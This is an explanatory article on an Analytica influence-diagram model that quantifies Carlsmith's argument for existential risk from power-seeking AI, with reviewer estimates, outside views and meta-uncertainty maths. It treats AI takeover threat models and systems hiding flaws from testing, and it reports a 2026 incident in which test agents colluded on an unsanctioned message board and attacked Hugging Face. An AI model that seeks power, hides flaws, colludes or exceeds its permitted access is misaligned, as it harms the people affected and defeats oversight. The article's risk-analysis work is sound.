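# Lonnie Chrisman's use of Analytica influence diagrams to model disagreements about AI risk

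## What is an influence diagram, and how did Chrisman come to model AI risk with one?

Lonnie Chrisman is a computer scientist and the chief technology officer of Lumina Decision Systems, the company behind Analytica, a program in which users draw a problem as a diagram and then compute with it. In August 2023 Chrisman, Sammy Martin and Aryeh Englander published an Analytica model of existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. People who have thought hard about that risk give very different estimates of it. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023) notes that one expert may say 15% and another 80% on the same question, a gap that would be odd between two weather forecasters. The three hoped a shared model would get the two sides arguing about particular assumptions instead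 of trading labels like "doomer".

Chrisman earned a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Carnegie Mellon University in 1996 and has led Analytica's development as Lumina's technology chief since 2003, according to his *Biography*. Machine learning, the field he trained in, relies on past data. But he writes in *Research* that his main question for decades has been how computers can help with decisions that have little or no precedent, such as a new government policy or an untried project. Decisions about a possible AI catastrophe are a very clear example. When Chrisman recommends Analytica, he is recommending his own company's product.

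### A diagram with three nodes

An influence diagram is a drawing of a decision. Its nodes are decisions, uncertain quantities and outcomes, and its arrows show which nodes inform which. For example, a fruit grower might have to choose between picking today and waiting a week for a riper crop. The diagram would have one node for the decision (pick or wait), one for the uncertain quantity (whether there is frost this week) and one for the outcome (income). Arrows run from the decision and the frost to the income, because the income depends on both. No arrow runs from the frost to the decision, because the grower has to choose before knowing whether there will be frost.

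Suppose picking today brings in $60,000 whatever happens, while waiting brings in $100,000 without frost and $20,000 with it. At a 30% chance of frost, waiting brings in an average of 0.7 × 100,000 + 0.3 × 20,000 = $76,000, so the grower should wait. The two choices break even at a 50% chance of frost. A neighbour who puts the chance at 10% should also wait, despite disagreeing with the grower about the weather, but one who puts it at 60% should pick today. Whether frost comes is a crux for all three, which in debates about AI risk means a question whose answer would change a person's conclusion. Their disagreement about the probability of frost affects what they should do only when their estimates fall on opposite sides of 50%.

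The grower may also be unsure of next week's fruit price. Analytica accepts a probability distribution (a spread of values, some likelier than others) instead of a single figure, and then runs a Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a price at random from the distribution, draws frost or no frost, computes the income, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The resulting incomes show how likely each level of income is. Results vary slightly between runs because the sample is finite.

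Analytica keeps large models readable with modules, which are nodes that open onto diagrams of their own. Those diagrams can hold further modules, so the top-level diagram stays simple even with hundreds of nodes underneath. An ordinary node has a definition (a number, a distribution or a formula) that a reader can open with a click. A node can also hold a table, such as every expert's estimate of the same probability, and Analytica then computes each expert's result side by side. Martin, Chrisman and Englander value these features mainly for transparency, since someone who knows the subject but cannot program should be able to see what the model does and change its inputs. Their model has roughly 150 objects, more than the free edition lets users build, but it can be opened and run in the free edition or a web browser.

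A node in Analytica can also be undefined. The 2023 model has some undefined nodes, which serve only as reminders of things to consider. The dashed arrows leading out of them don't carry calculations.

### From a map of disagreements to MTAIR

The idea of drawing the AI risk debate came from Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). In August 2019 they published a map of controversial hypotheses in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their overseers intend. CHAI's announcement, *Rohin Shah Publishes “Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment”* (2019), describes the map as showing how those hypotheses relate to each other. The boxes hold questions, such as whether the first AI with general human-level ability will behave like a single goal-directed agent, and arrows lead from possible answers to other hypotheses,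 scenarios and research approaches. The map has no probabilities. Cottier and Shah also left out premises that hardly anyone in AI safety disputed. That made sense for their purpose, but it means the map covers disagreements within the field, and a sceptic who rejects one of the shared premises will not find that objection on it.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project aimed to expand this map and then quantify it. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the project. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Englander's employer, funded it for a year, and members from outside the laboratory volunteered. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement, and the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy supported later work. The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), acknowledges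 its debt to Cottier and Shah and describes a first software version that can accept probabilities as inputs.

On MTAIR's map, blue nodes hold hypotheses and debated propositions, green nodes hold research agendas for making AI safe, and red nodes hold catastrophe scenarios. In the map, progress in hardware, neuroscience and AI itself influences how advanced AI arrives, which in turn influences the catastrophes. In one broad kind of catastrophe, a misaligned AI, or a coalition, gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. In the other, people lose control gradually, possibly without anyone seizing it. The map also includes a decision, so it has the same elements as the fruit grower's diagram. *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, a case study on Analytica's website, points out an investment node that represents the choice of which research to fund.

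One chain of nodes starts with whether advanced AI will be agent-like, pursuing goals across many situations, or more like a collection of separate services. An agent-like AI would more plausibly try to modify itself or design a successor. Whether it could succeed is a separate question, and the answer partly determines whether AI could go very quickly from roughly human level to far beyond it, which is called a fast takeoff. A fast takeoff would leave people less time to notice and correct mistakes, which affects the probability of catastrophe. Two people might both think catastrophe is unlikely, one because she doubts that AI systems will have goals of their own, the other because he expects self-improvement to be slow and expensive. They agree about the outcome but disagree about earlier nodes, so an experiment that changed her mind might not change his.

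An arrow on this map means that information about the first node should change the estimate for the second. The first often causes the second, but it need not. For example, MTAIR grounds the debate about takeoff in a module of analogies, including human evolution. Human evolution is much-disputed evidence about how quickly intelligence can grow, but it will not cause a takeoff in any useful sense.

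This first stage used only words and arrows. In a second stage, experts would assign probabilities to the nodes, and a Monte Carlo simulation would use them to calculate the probabilities of the catastrophes. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a post by the MTAIR team, explains that experts who give a date for advanced AI may be answering different questions, because they understand the term differently. The team therefore began a step earlier, with pile sorting, a method from sociology and anthropology. Participants sort cards bearing technical terms into groups and explain their groupings aloud. Team members had tried this among themselves but not yet with outside experts. They also acknowledged that the conceptual map might be more valuable than any numbers. The model Chrisman later helped build was much narrower than this plan, since it quantifies one published argument,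 by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.

### Why Analytica, and what the choice cost

The MTAIR team, rather than Chrisman, chose Analytica for the project's first, qualitative phase. The Analytica case study credits that phase to seven researchers, who did not include Chrisman. It mentions Chrisman and Max Henrion, Lumina's founder and chief executive, only as Englander's collaborators in the later attempt at quantification.

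Manheim explained the choice of Analytica in December 2021, in a reply to David Johnston's forum question *Who is working on structured crowd forecasting?* (2021). He said that there were few other good options, that he already knew the software, and that the company was happy to support the work. He had spoken with Lumina beforehand, but neither he nor Lumina names Chrisman in describing that early phase.

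Johnston wanted to know how Analytica compared with a large Bayesian network. In a Bayesian network, each node has a table giving the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of its parents, the nodes that point to it. Manheim's first complaint was how much work it takes to fill in those tables. Suppose a yes-or-no node has three yes-or-no parents. The parents can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, and since "yes" and "no" must add up to 100%, an expert has to supply one probability for each combination. One of the eight questions might be "how likely is a fast takeoff if AI is agent-like, cannot redesign itself, and hardware is cheap?" With ten such parents, the expert has to supply 1,024 probabilities. With three parents and five levels for every node, the number is 500, because each of the 125 combinations needs four probabilities. An Analytica user can often write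 one formula instead of filling in a table.

Manheim had other objections to Bayesian networks. They divide continuous quantities into discrete levels, and he thought the ways around this were too complicated for the team. (Chrisman's doctoral thesis, which he lists among his technical reports in *Presentations, Videos, Podcast interviews*, was about one of those ways.) MTAIR drew its map long before it had numbers, so it needed software that let a modeller leave parts undefined until later, and Manheim knew of no Bayesian network software that did. A Bayesian network also requires its builder to make many independence assumptions, and if one is wrong, large parts of the network need redoing.

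Johnston was not fully persuaded. He wrote that once the MTAIR graph had conditional probabilities on it, he would consider it a Bayesian network. Mathematically, this seems mostly right. When every node in a diagram without loops has a formula or distribution that depends only on its parents, the diagram fixes a joint probability distribution over all its nodes, and a missing arrow is an assumption about independence, whichever program is used. Manheim's better point is the practical one that Analytica allows algebraic relations between real-valued nodes and can index a node to different viewpoints, which is convenient when the model is about those viewpoints.

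Manheim conceded that Analytica does not by itself infer causes from evidence. Wet grass is the usual teaching example of this kind of inference in Bayesian networks. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and the grass is wet on 80% of rainy days and 1% of dry ones. If the grass is wet, the probability that it rained is 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.008), or about 95%. A Bayesian network can calculate this using the same arrow that runs from rain to grass, whereas in Analytica the modeller has to build the backward step explicitly. This is a drawback for modelling AI risk. If a deployed system one day resists shutdown, a Bayesian network could raise the probability of every upstream hypothesis that predicted it at once, while a user of an ordinary forward-running Analytica model would have to work out the new inputs and enter them by hand.

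### AMTAIR: letting language models draw the network

A later project returned to Bayesian networks and used language models to build them. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, presents a two-stage system called AMTAIR. A language model first lists a text's claims in an indented hierarchy, with each cause beneath its effect. It then adds probabilities, and ordinary software turns the result into a network. Meyer applied the system to Carlsmith's argument. Arrows in AMTAIR stand for causes, a narrower meaning than they had in MTAIR.

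Meyer was motivated by the time it takes to do this by hand, which *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, the thesis's second chapter, estimates at 200 to 400 expert-hours per argument. The chapter is less reliable on MTAIR's history. It describes the team as translating arguments into Bayesian networks, but Manheim had explained that they chose not to do this.

*Appendix M* of the thesis reports that AMTAIR had an F1 score of about 0.75 to 0.80 on well-structured arguments. F1 penalises both missing and invented pieces, and a perfect match scores 1. Performance fell by about 20% on informal blog posts. The system worked 50 to 100 times faster than a person, and its probabilities were within 0.15 of expert estimates in 70% of cases. That tolerance is wide for an argument like Carlsmith's, which multiplies six probabilities. Six steps at 65% each give 7.5%, but raising every step by 0.15 gives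 26%, and lowering every step by 0.15 gives 1.6%. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, but a catastrophe probability from an unreviewed extraction still shouldn't be relied on. In the thesis's *Conclusion*, Meyer asks for human review wherever the stakes are high, partly because the system struggles with unstated assumptions.

Language models have improved a lot since the spring of 2025, so a rerun would probably recover the structure better. The probabilities are harder to recover because people also disagree about which ones a text implies. Johannes and Jelena Meyer independently turned the same texts into diagrams by hand. According to *Appendix M*, their diagrams shared roughly 85% of the main causal relationships and about 70% of the nodes, but their probability estimates had a correlation of only about 0.6. It is therefore safer to ask authors for their probabilities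 than to infer them from the text.

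## How does the 2023 model turn opinions into a probability of catastrophe?

At its core, the 2023 model multiplies the user's probabilities for six questions. The questions come from Joe Carlsmith, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asked how likely it is that by 2070 people will permanently lose control of the world to AI systems they built. His argument concerns what he calls APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such a system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, like scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world, and that model is fairly accurate about what the system could gain from having power over people.

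### Carlsmith's argument

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Probability that all premises so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
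| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The probabilities in the middle column are conditional. For example, Carlsmith estimated a 65% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster caused by power-seeking AI if the first three premises were true. His unconditional estimate, in the right-hand column, is 14%.

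The two 40% estimates lower the result most. On premise 3, Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, because developers reward behaviour they can measure and don't directly control the goals behind it. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and he thought ordinary testing would expose many problems before deployment unless the system successfully hid them. On premise 5, he pointed out that a trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of disempowering humanity. He thought the world might respond in time, but he was far from certain.

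Carlsmith asked readers not to put much weight on any of these numbers. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so an argument with more steps tends to produce a lower answer. He tried merging the six premises into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, but said this was a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true, so he would have added a percentage point or two to his estimate. When he used low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

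Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the 2019 map of alignment hypotheses, assigned his own probabilities to the argument's premises before looking at Carlsmith's. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, and that he would raise it to about 4% after reconsidering premise 4.

Carlsmith has become more worried. In May 2022 he added a note to the report putting his estimate above 10%. In November 2025 he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. The later figure isn't strictly an update of the earlier one, since it has no 2070 deadline and isn't limited to the six premises.

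### Six sliders and a menu of reviewers

The 2023 model opens with six sliders, one for each premise. Resting the cursor on a question brings up a description. Below the sliders are the running products, like those in the right-hand column above. The user can choose a date other than 2070. This doesn't change the arithmetic, but a later date should lead the user to enter higher probabilities.

A screenshot in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* shows example inputs that give a 0.37% chance of catastrophe. The article notes that many AI safety specialists would find this extremely optimistic. Setting six sliders to about 39% each would give the same result, so six moderate doubts can combine to make the probability of catastrophe very small.

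A menu then lets the user switch to other people's estimates. Open Philanthropy had asked researchers to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities. Twelve of these reviews appear in Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). The table gives six of them, ordered by overall estimate.

| Reviewer | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Own overall estimate |
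|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

The philosopher David Thorstad and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo almost agree about whether APS systems will be feasible. Nearly all of the large gap between their results comes from premises 3 and 5. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, so a model that only multiplies his inputs understates what he believes. He was one of the reviewers who worried that arguments with many stages bias the answer downwards.

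The highest overall estimate, above 77%, came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It is missing from the table because he didn't give a separate probability for each of the six premises. He gave 85% for premise 1, 95% for something like premise 3 conditional only on premise 1, and a single 95% for the rest of the argument. The 2023 model shows blanks for a few reviewers, which the article attributes to their reluctance to accept Carlsmith's breakdown. Leaving these inputs blank is honest, but it excludes people who reject the questions from the comparison, which in Soares's case would remove the most pessimistic reviewer.

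The article reports a median of 9.15% among the reviewers, but a typical reviewer was considerably less worried. The median of the twelve overall estimates is under 3%, and seven of the twelve are at 3.5% or lower. The reported figure is probably the product of the median answers to the six questions, which is about 9%. That would make it the estimate of an imaginary reviewer who gave the median answer to every question.

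### How the numbers have aged

Carlsmith posted most of the reviews in December 2021, then added Eli Lifland's in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023, although the article dates them to August 2022. The reviews are best read as beliefs from around 2022, when a reviewer could reasonably give premise 1 a probability of 10%, as David Wallace did, or 25%, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did.

Those two figures now look much too low. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. These agents may not have met every part of Carlsmith's definition, but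 2070 is still 44 years away. As for incentives, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, October 2026) reports Meta's chief executive as saying that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for its personal agent, Muse, in a month and a half.

The first two sliders should probably be close to 100% today. If the other four stay at Carlsmith's 2021 values, the result rises from about 5% to about 10%. But his 40% for premise 3 should probably change too, because it was partly based on researchers having 50 years to work on the problem. If APS systems arrive decades earlier, researchers will have had much less time.

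More capable AI does not by itself show whether the later premises are true. Thorstad still rejects the argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). The instrumental convergence thesis holds, roughly, that agents with very different goals would all find power useful for reaching them. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. If the first two premises were set to 100% and his old answers to the rest were kept, his estimate would still be only about 0.00015%.

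### Adding the outside view

Carlsmith's breakdown is an inside view, an estimate built from the steps by which something would happen. Martin, Chrisman and Englander also wanted an outside view, which draws on comparable cases. Their article discusses five classes that AI catastrophe might belong to:

- The arrival of a new species. Humans displaced other animals largely through intelligence, and a more intelligent AI might displace humans. Carlsmith found this suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate, and chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can steer how they build AI.
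- Past predictions of catastrophe, many of which were wrong despite detailed arguments. One possible reason is "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to underestimate how hard people will work to prevent a disaster once someone warns them about it.
- Claims that this is the most important century. A person who reasons as if they were a random draw from everyone who will ever live should doubt that they happen to live in the decisive one. Against this, the writer Holden Karnofsky argues that economic growth is close to its all-time high and can't continue for more than a few thousand years, so the present is unusual anyway.
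- Long-range futurism, where forecasters get little feedback on whether their methods work.
- Predictions about transformative technologies, which often overestimate the impact. The article quotes superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) who expected AI's old pattern of rapid progress followed by a plateau to repeat itself this decade. This hasn't happened so far, so their argument deserves less weight now than in 2023.

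These classes overlap, and they don't all support the same conclusion about risk. The user enters two credences, one for each of two outside-view framings, rather than a number for each of the five classes. Each credence runs from 0 (these considerations imply no risk) to 1 (they imply certain catastrophe). The considerations are in undefined nodes, which the model's calculation doesn't use.

The article describes a credence as similar to a likelihood in statistics, which is a little confusing because a likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true. The sliders represent something closer to the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. For example, someone can think that failed doomsday predictions are exactly what one would expect in a safe world without having said how safe they think the world is.

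The model uses weights to combine the outside view with the Carlsmith-based part. The outside view always has a weight of 1, and the user chooses the weight of the Carlsmith-based part. Other weights determine how much the user and each reviewer count within the Carlsmith-based part, and how much each of the two framings counts within the outside view. The model then displays a credence for each part and a final credence that combines them.

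The article explains what the weights mean but doesn't give the formula. If it were a simple weighted average, for example, 5% from the Carlsmith part with a weight of 3 and 1% from the outside view with a weight of 1 would give (3 × 5% + 1 × 1%) ÷ 4 = 4%. Equal weights would give 3%.

The choice of formula matters when the two views are far apart. If the outside view gives 0.01%, a simple average weighted 3 to 1 towards the Carlsmith figure gives about 3.8%, because even an outside view of zero would lower that figure by only a quarter. A weighted geometric average of the odds, also a common way to combine forecasts, gives about 1.1%. A sceptic would want to know which formula the model uses before accepting the final number. The authors thought it nearly impossible to merge inside and outside views in any deep way, and they presented the weights as a first attempt.

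### Does it pass its own tests?

Martin, Chrisman and Englander propose three tests for a useful model: transparency, interactivity and explicit uncertainty. Their model does best on interactivity, since a user can change one slider and watch the result move, or compare Lifland's answers with Garfinkel's. It also makes uncertainty explicit, since it can replace each single probability with a spread of values, although that spread is hard to interpret.

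The model's transparency is a more mixed success. Its arithmetic is easy to follow, but so is multiplying six numbers in a spreadsheet, and Carlsmith had already tried a version in Guesstimate, another tool for calculating with ranges. It is hard to tell whether two users who both enter 40% for premise 3 mean the same thing by it, and no software can fix that.

The model also depends on one company, Lumina. The desktop editions of Analytica need Microsoft Windows. The model exceeds the free edition's size limit, so anyone who wants to extend it substantially will probably need a paid licence. The browser version runs on Lumina's cloud platform and will last only as long as Lumina keeps it there. It is unclear whether the 2023 copy still runs. Its authors shared the model "in open-source tradition", and a plain file with the formulas would have been a useful backup.

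### Objections from a workshop

A comment under the article describes a workshop on the model with fellows of PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety. Much of the discussion was about what the six questions mean.

Premise 3 caused the most trouble. The participants took "alignment is hard" to mean that at least one APS system somewhere is misaligned, and that any given deployed system has a reasonable chance of being misaligned. But careful developers might also have built aligned systems, which could help with defence. A user answering premise 4 therefore has to average over very different worlds. Suppose half of these worlds have aligned defenders and half don't, and the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster is 30% with them and 90% without. The right answer is 60%, but a user who pictures only worlds without aligned defenders will enter 90%. Several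 participants suggested splitting premise 3 into the chance that someone builds misaligned systems and the difficulty of building aligned ones, which seems like a clear improvement.

They also found the trillion-dollar threshold unnatural. An AI might gain power quietly, through manipulation or legal means, without first causing that much damage. It was unclear whether money spent on defence counted towards the total.

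The participants found "advanced capabilities" too vague and suggested replacing it with measurable skills such as hacking or producing propaganda. The order in which abilities arrive could also matter. A system that understands its strategic position but plans poorly might try to manipulate people and get caught, which would give a useful warning. A system with dangerous skills but little understanding of the world might still do something disastrous, such as designing and releasing a bioweapon.

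The commenter also argued that forecasters understand APS systems less well than artificial general intelligence (AGI), so existing AGI forecasts are hard to reuse for premise 1. One person who replied agreed that the APS definition was too vague, but argued that AGI was a worse concept because an AI could become dangerous without ever matching every human ability. The reply is persuasive about which concept matters for risk, but it doesn't make premise 1 easier to forecast.

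Another objection was that the model leaves out catastrophes without a power-seeking AI, such as rapid technological or social changes that spiral out of control with no bad actor behind them. Carlsmith excluded these deliberately, but they could be a large part of the total risk. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, estimates a 12% chance of an AGI-related existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070, with half of that coming from losing control of an AGI. The product of the six sliders therefore estimates the probability of one kind of AI catastrophe, and people who worry mainly about other kinds could enter low numbers without being optimistic about AI.

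The participants wanted to give the outside view more weight than the default settings did, and suggested equal weights. This was partly because financial markets in 2023 did not seem to be pricing in transformative AI soon.

### Would an economist call it a model?

On the podcast EconTalk in 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen challenged people worried about AI catastrophe to produce a mathematical model of it. He had asked well-informed people for one and concluded that none existed after some 20 years of discussion. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* links to a prediction market on whether he would publicly acknowledge such a model by 15 October 2023. In a comment collected in *All of Joe Brenton's Comments + Replies*, Brenton suggested that the 2023 model might be enough for the market to resolve to yes.

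Sammy Martin thought the model plausibly qualified because it follows a series of causal steps, each conditional on the ones before. More detailed technical models could supply the probabilities for the early steps, but Martin thought expert judgement was the right tool for the later ones. He argued that nobody has an equation for the probability of a war over Taiwan, and that analysts use war games and expert opinion instead.

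Another commenter doubted that this would satisfy Cowen, because economists distinguish a model from a survey. An economist would want to model the AI companies, the AI systems, regulators and perhaps hackers, each with their own incentives, and see what follows from their interaction. The commenter thought the claim that misaligned AI can cause catastrophes was hand-wavy and most needed modelling.

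The commenter's point is the stronger one, at least as a description of what the three authors built. Suppose a government makes AI companies liable for any damage their systems cause. In a model of incentives, companies would respond by testing more or deploying later, which would change the risk. In the 2023 model, the risk stays the same until a user decides that liability makes premise 4 less likely and moves the slider. Martin is right that expert judgement may be the best available source for some of the inputs, but the model takes that judgement as given and only calculates what follows from it.

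## Does being less sure of the probabilities make the risk smaller?

Hardly anyone who enters 40% for one of Carlsmith's premises is sure that 40% is right. In the 2022 essay *"Dissolving" AI Risk*, Froolow, a pseudonymous writer with a background in health economics, tried to account for this doubt. Froolow asked 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk a version of Carlsmith's questions. Multiplying the typical answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Froolow then used a spreadsheet to pick a random respondent's answer for each question and multiply the answers together, 5,000 times. The headline figure from those 5,000 results was 1.6%.

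The estimated risk falls similarly in the 2023 model. Carlsmith's original probabilities give a risk of about 5%. When Martin, Chrisman and Englander make all six probabilities less certain in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, the median result drops to about 0.75%. They use the term meta-uncertainty for a spread of possible values for a probability that is itself a judgement.

It would be very strange if being less sure of the probabilities made the risk itself smaller. People could then make themselves safer by forgetting what they know about AI, and research that informed them better would raise the risk.

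### How the model adds doubt

The model represents a probability p by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), because an ordinary bell curve for p itself would extend below 0% and above 100%. A probability of 10% has log-odds of −2.2, 50% has 0, 90% has 2.2, and 99% has 4.6. Log-odds can be any number, so the model can draw them from a bell curve and convert them back to probabilities, which then follow a logit-normal distribution.

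For each premise, the model centres the distribution on the median answer of the reviewers the user selects and sets its width by how much the reviewers' log-odds vary. The fitted distribution is close to uniform on premise 1 (whether APS systems will be feasible), while most of it is near 100% on premise 6 (whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe). Users can also centre the distributions on their own answers and keep the reviewers' spread, or widen all six distributions by the same amount. The authors got from 5% to 0.75% by widening them equally.

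One extreme answer can affect the width a lot. On premise 3, the difficulty of alignment, David Thorstad's 0.1% has log-odds of −6.9, while the next-lowest answer, 15%, has −1.7. Among the ten reviewers who answered this question as Carlsmith asked it, leaving out Thorstad would reduce the standard deviation of the log-odds from about 2.5 to about 1.1.

The spread of the reviewers' estimates measures how much they disagree, not how unsure each of them is. Ten experts could all say 40% and still feel very unsure. The authors accept that putting a spread on your own probability means being uncertain about what you believe, and they suggest reading the spread as a sign of how far new information could change your estimate.

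### The median falls, but the mean doesn't

Suppose a catastrophe requires two premises to be true, and someone thinks each premise is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. Learning one premise's probability wouldn't help them guess the other's. The four possible combinations are therefore equally likely, and two of them pair a low value with a high one.

| | Both 10% | One 10%, one 90% (two ways) | Both 90% | Mean | Median |
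|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe if both premises hold | 1% | 9% | 81% | 25% | 9% |
| Catastrophe unless both premises hold | 99% | 91% | 19% | 75% | 91% |

Without meta-uncertainty, this person would enter 50% for each premise and get 25%. Adding the spread lowers the median to 9%, because one low value is enough to make the product small, but leaves the mean at 25%, because the 81% case offsets the lower ones.

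This follows from an identity the authors quote:

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y)

E means the average, and cov(x, y), the covariance, measures whether x and y tend to be high together. If x and y are independent, the covariance is zero and the average of the product equals the product of the averages.

Froolow's results fit this. The 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds, which very low results pull down sharply. The ordinary mean of the same 5,000 results is about 9.7%. Multiplying together the ordinary mean answer to each question also gives about 9.7%, so the spread in the answers had essentially no effect on the mean.

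The mean probability is the right figure for most decisions. In the fruit grower's example, waiting a week earned $76,000 on average at a 30% chance of frost. Suppose the grower now thinks there is a 75% chance that the true probability is 10% and a 25% chance that it is 90%. The median is 10%, but the mean is still 30%, so waiting still earns an average of 0.75 × 92,000 + 0.25 × 28,000 = $76,000. A grower who used the median would expect $92,000, which is $16,000 too high.

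Froolow's main claim was that the world is more likely than not one where the risk is below 3%, which is a claim about the distribution rather than the 1.6% figure. This could be useful if people can find out whether they are in such a world before choosing a policy. If they have to choose now, the small chance of a very high risk gets its full weight in the decision.

The authors overstate when they write that more meta-uncertainty lowers the median of a product whatever the shape of the distribution. Suppose the probability of each of two premises has a 90% chance of being 55% and a 10% chance of being 5%. The mean for each is 50%, but the median of the product is about 30%, higher than the 25% it would be if both probabilities were exactly 50%.

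In their model, the mean also falls a little, from 5.1% to about 4.1% with a standard deviation of 2 on all six log-odds. It falls because they hold each premise's median fixed while widening its distribution, which pulls the premise's mean towards 50%. Four of Carlsmith's six probabilities are above 50%, so the product goes down. They note that holding the means fixed instead would remove the effect.

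### Do the answers move together?

The 2023 model treats the six spreads as independent. Its authors say that the real covariances probably aren't zero, but they don't estimate them.

When the premises' probabilities covary, more doubt can make the risk much higher. If the two premises in the example are always both 10% or both 90%, the result is either 1% or 81%, and the mean rises from 25% to 41%.

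Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so they should already allow for links between the events themselves. The covariance here is between errors of judgement. Someone who underestimates how hard alignment is may also underestimate how hard it would be to stop a misaligned system. Carlsmith warned of a related problem: people may struggle to imagine having learned that the earlier premises were true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

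The published reviews allow a rough test, using the nine reviewers who answered all six questions. Multiplying each reviewer's own answers and averaging the nine results gives about 11%. Averaging the answers to each question first and then multiplying gives 5.6%, which is what the mean would be if the answers were independent. In Froolow's survey, the mean is about 17% if each respondent's answers stay together and 9.7% if they are shuffled between respondents. Nine reviewers is a tiny sample, but assuming independence roughly halves the mean in both groups.

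Correlation might also seem to explain a discrepancy in the 2023 article. The article reports a median risk of 9.15% (probably the product of the median answers), but its fitted curve implies that half of experts would put the risk below 1%. If the reviewers fell in the same order on every question, from least to most worried, the same reviewer would give the median answer each time, and the curve's median would also be 9.15%.

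But the reviewers are much less consistent than that. The median of the nine reviewers' own products is 3.5%, and shuffling their answers lowers it only to about 3%. Correlation therefore seems to explain little of the gap between 3.5% and the curve's figure of under 1%. A likelier cause is the shape of the fitted distributions, which a few extreme answers made very wide. This can't be settled without knowing which answers went into the fit and how they were entered. For example, one anonymous reviewer gave "<<1%" for premise 5, and the result depends on the number the authors used for it.

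Correlation matters more at the top of the curve, where only about 5% of experts exceed 27%. Two of the nine reviewers, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, gave high probabilities for all six premises, which multiply to 30% or more. Drawing each probability independently rarely produces six high values at once.

A later survey shows a similar gap. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports superforecasters' combined estimates for the six premises as 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. These multiply to about 0.2%, but the group's combined estimate that all six were true was 1%. The gap could come from correlated answers or from individual forecasters whose overall estimates didn't match their estimates for the premises, and the combined figures aren't enough to separate these explanations.

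### Turning the argument upside down

Carlsmith's argument is conjunctive: catastrophe requires all six premises to be true. Nate Soares thinks survival is the conjunctive outcome, because it requires someone to build an aligned AI and then use it quickly to end the danger from everyone else's AI, and many things have to go right for that to happen. In a model like this, more meta-uncertainty raises the median risk. The second row of the table is a small example, with a median of 91% and a mean of 75%.

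Rewording the premises doesn't reverse the effect. Replacing "alignment is hard" at 40% with "alignment is not hard" at 60% leaves Carlsmith's argument and its whole distribution unchanged. The effect reverses only if someone makes a different claim about the world: that disaster is the default unless several things go right.

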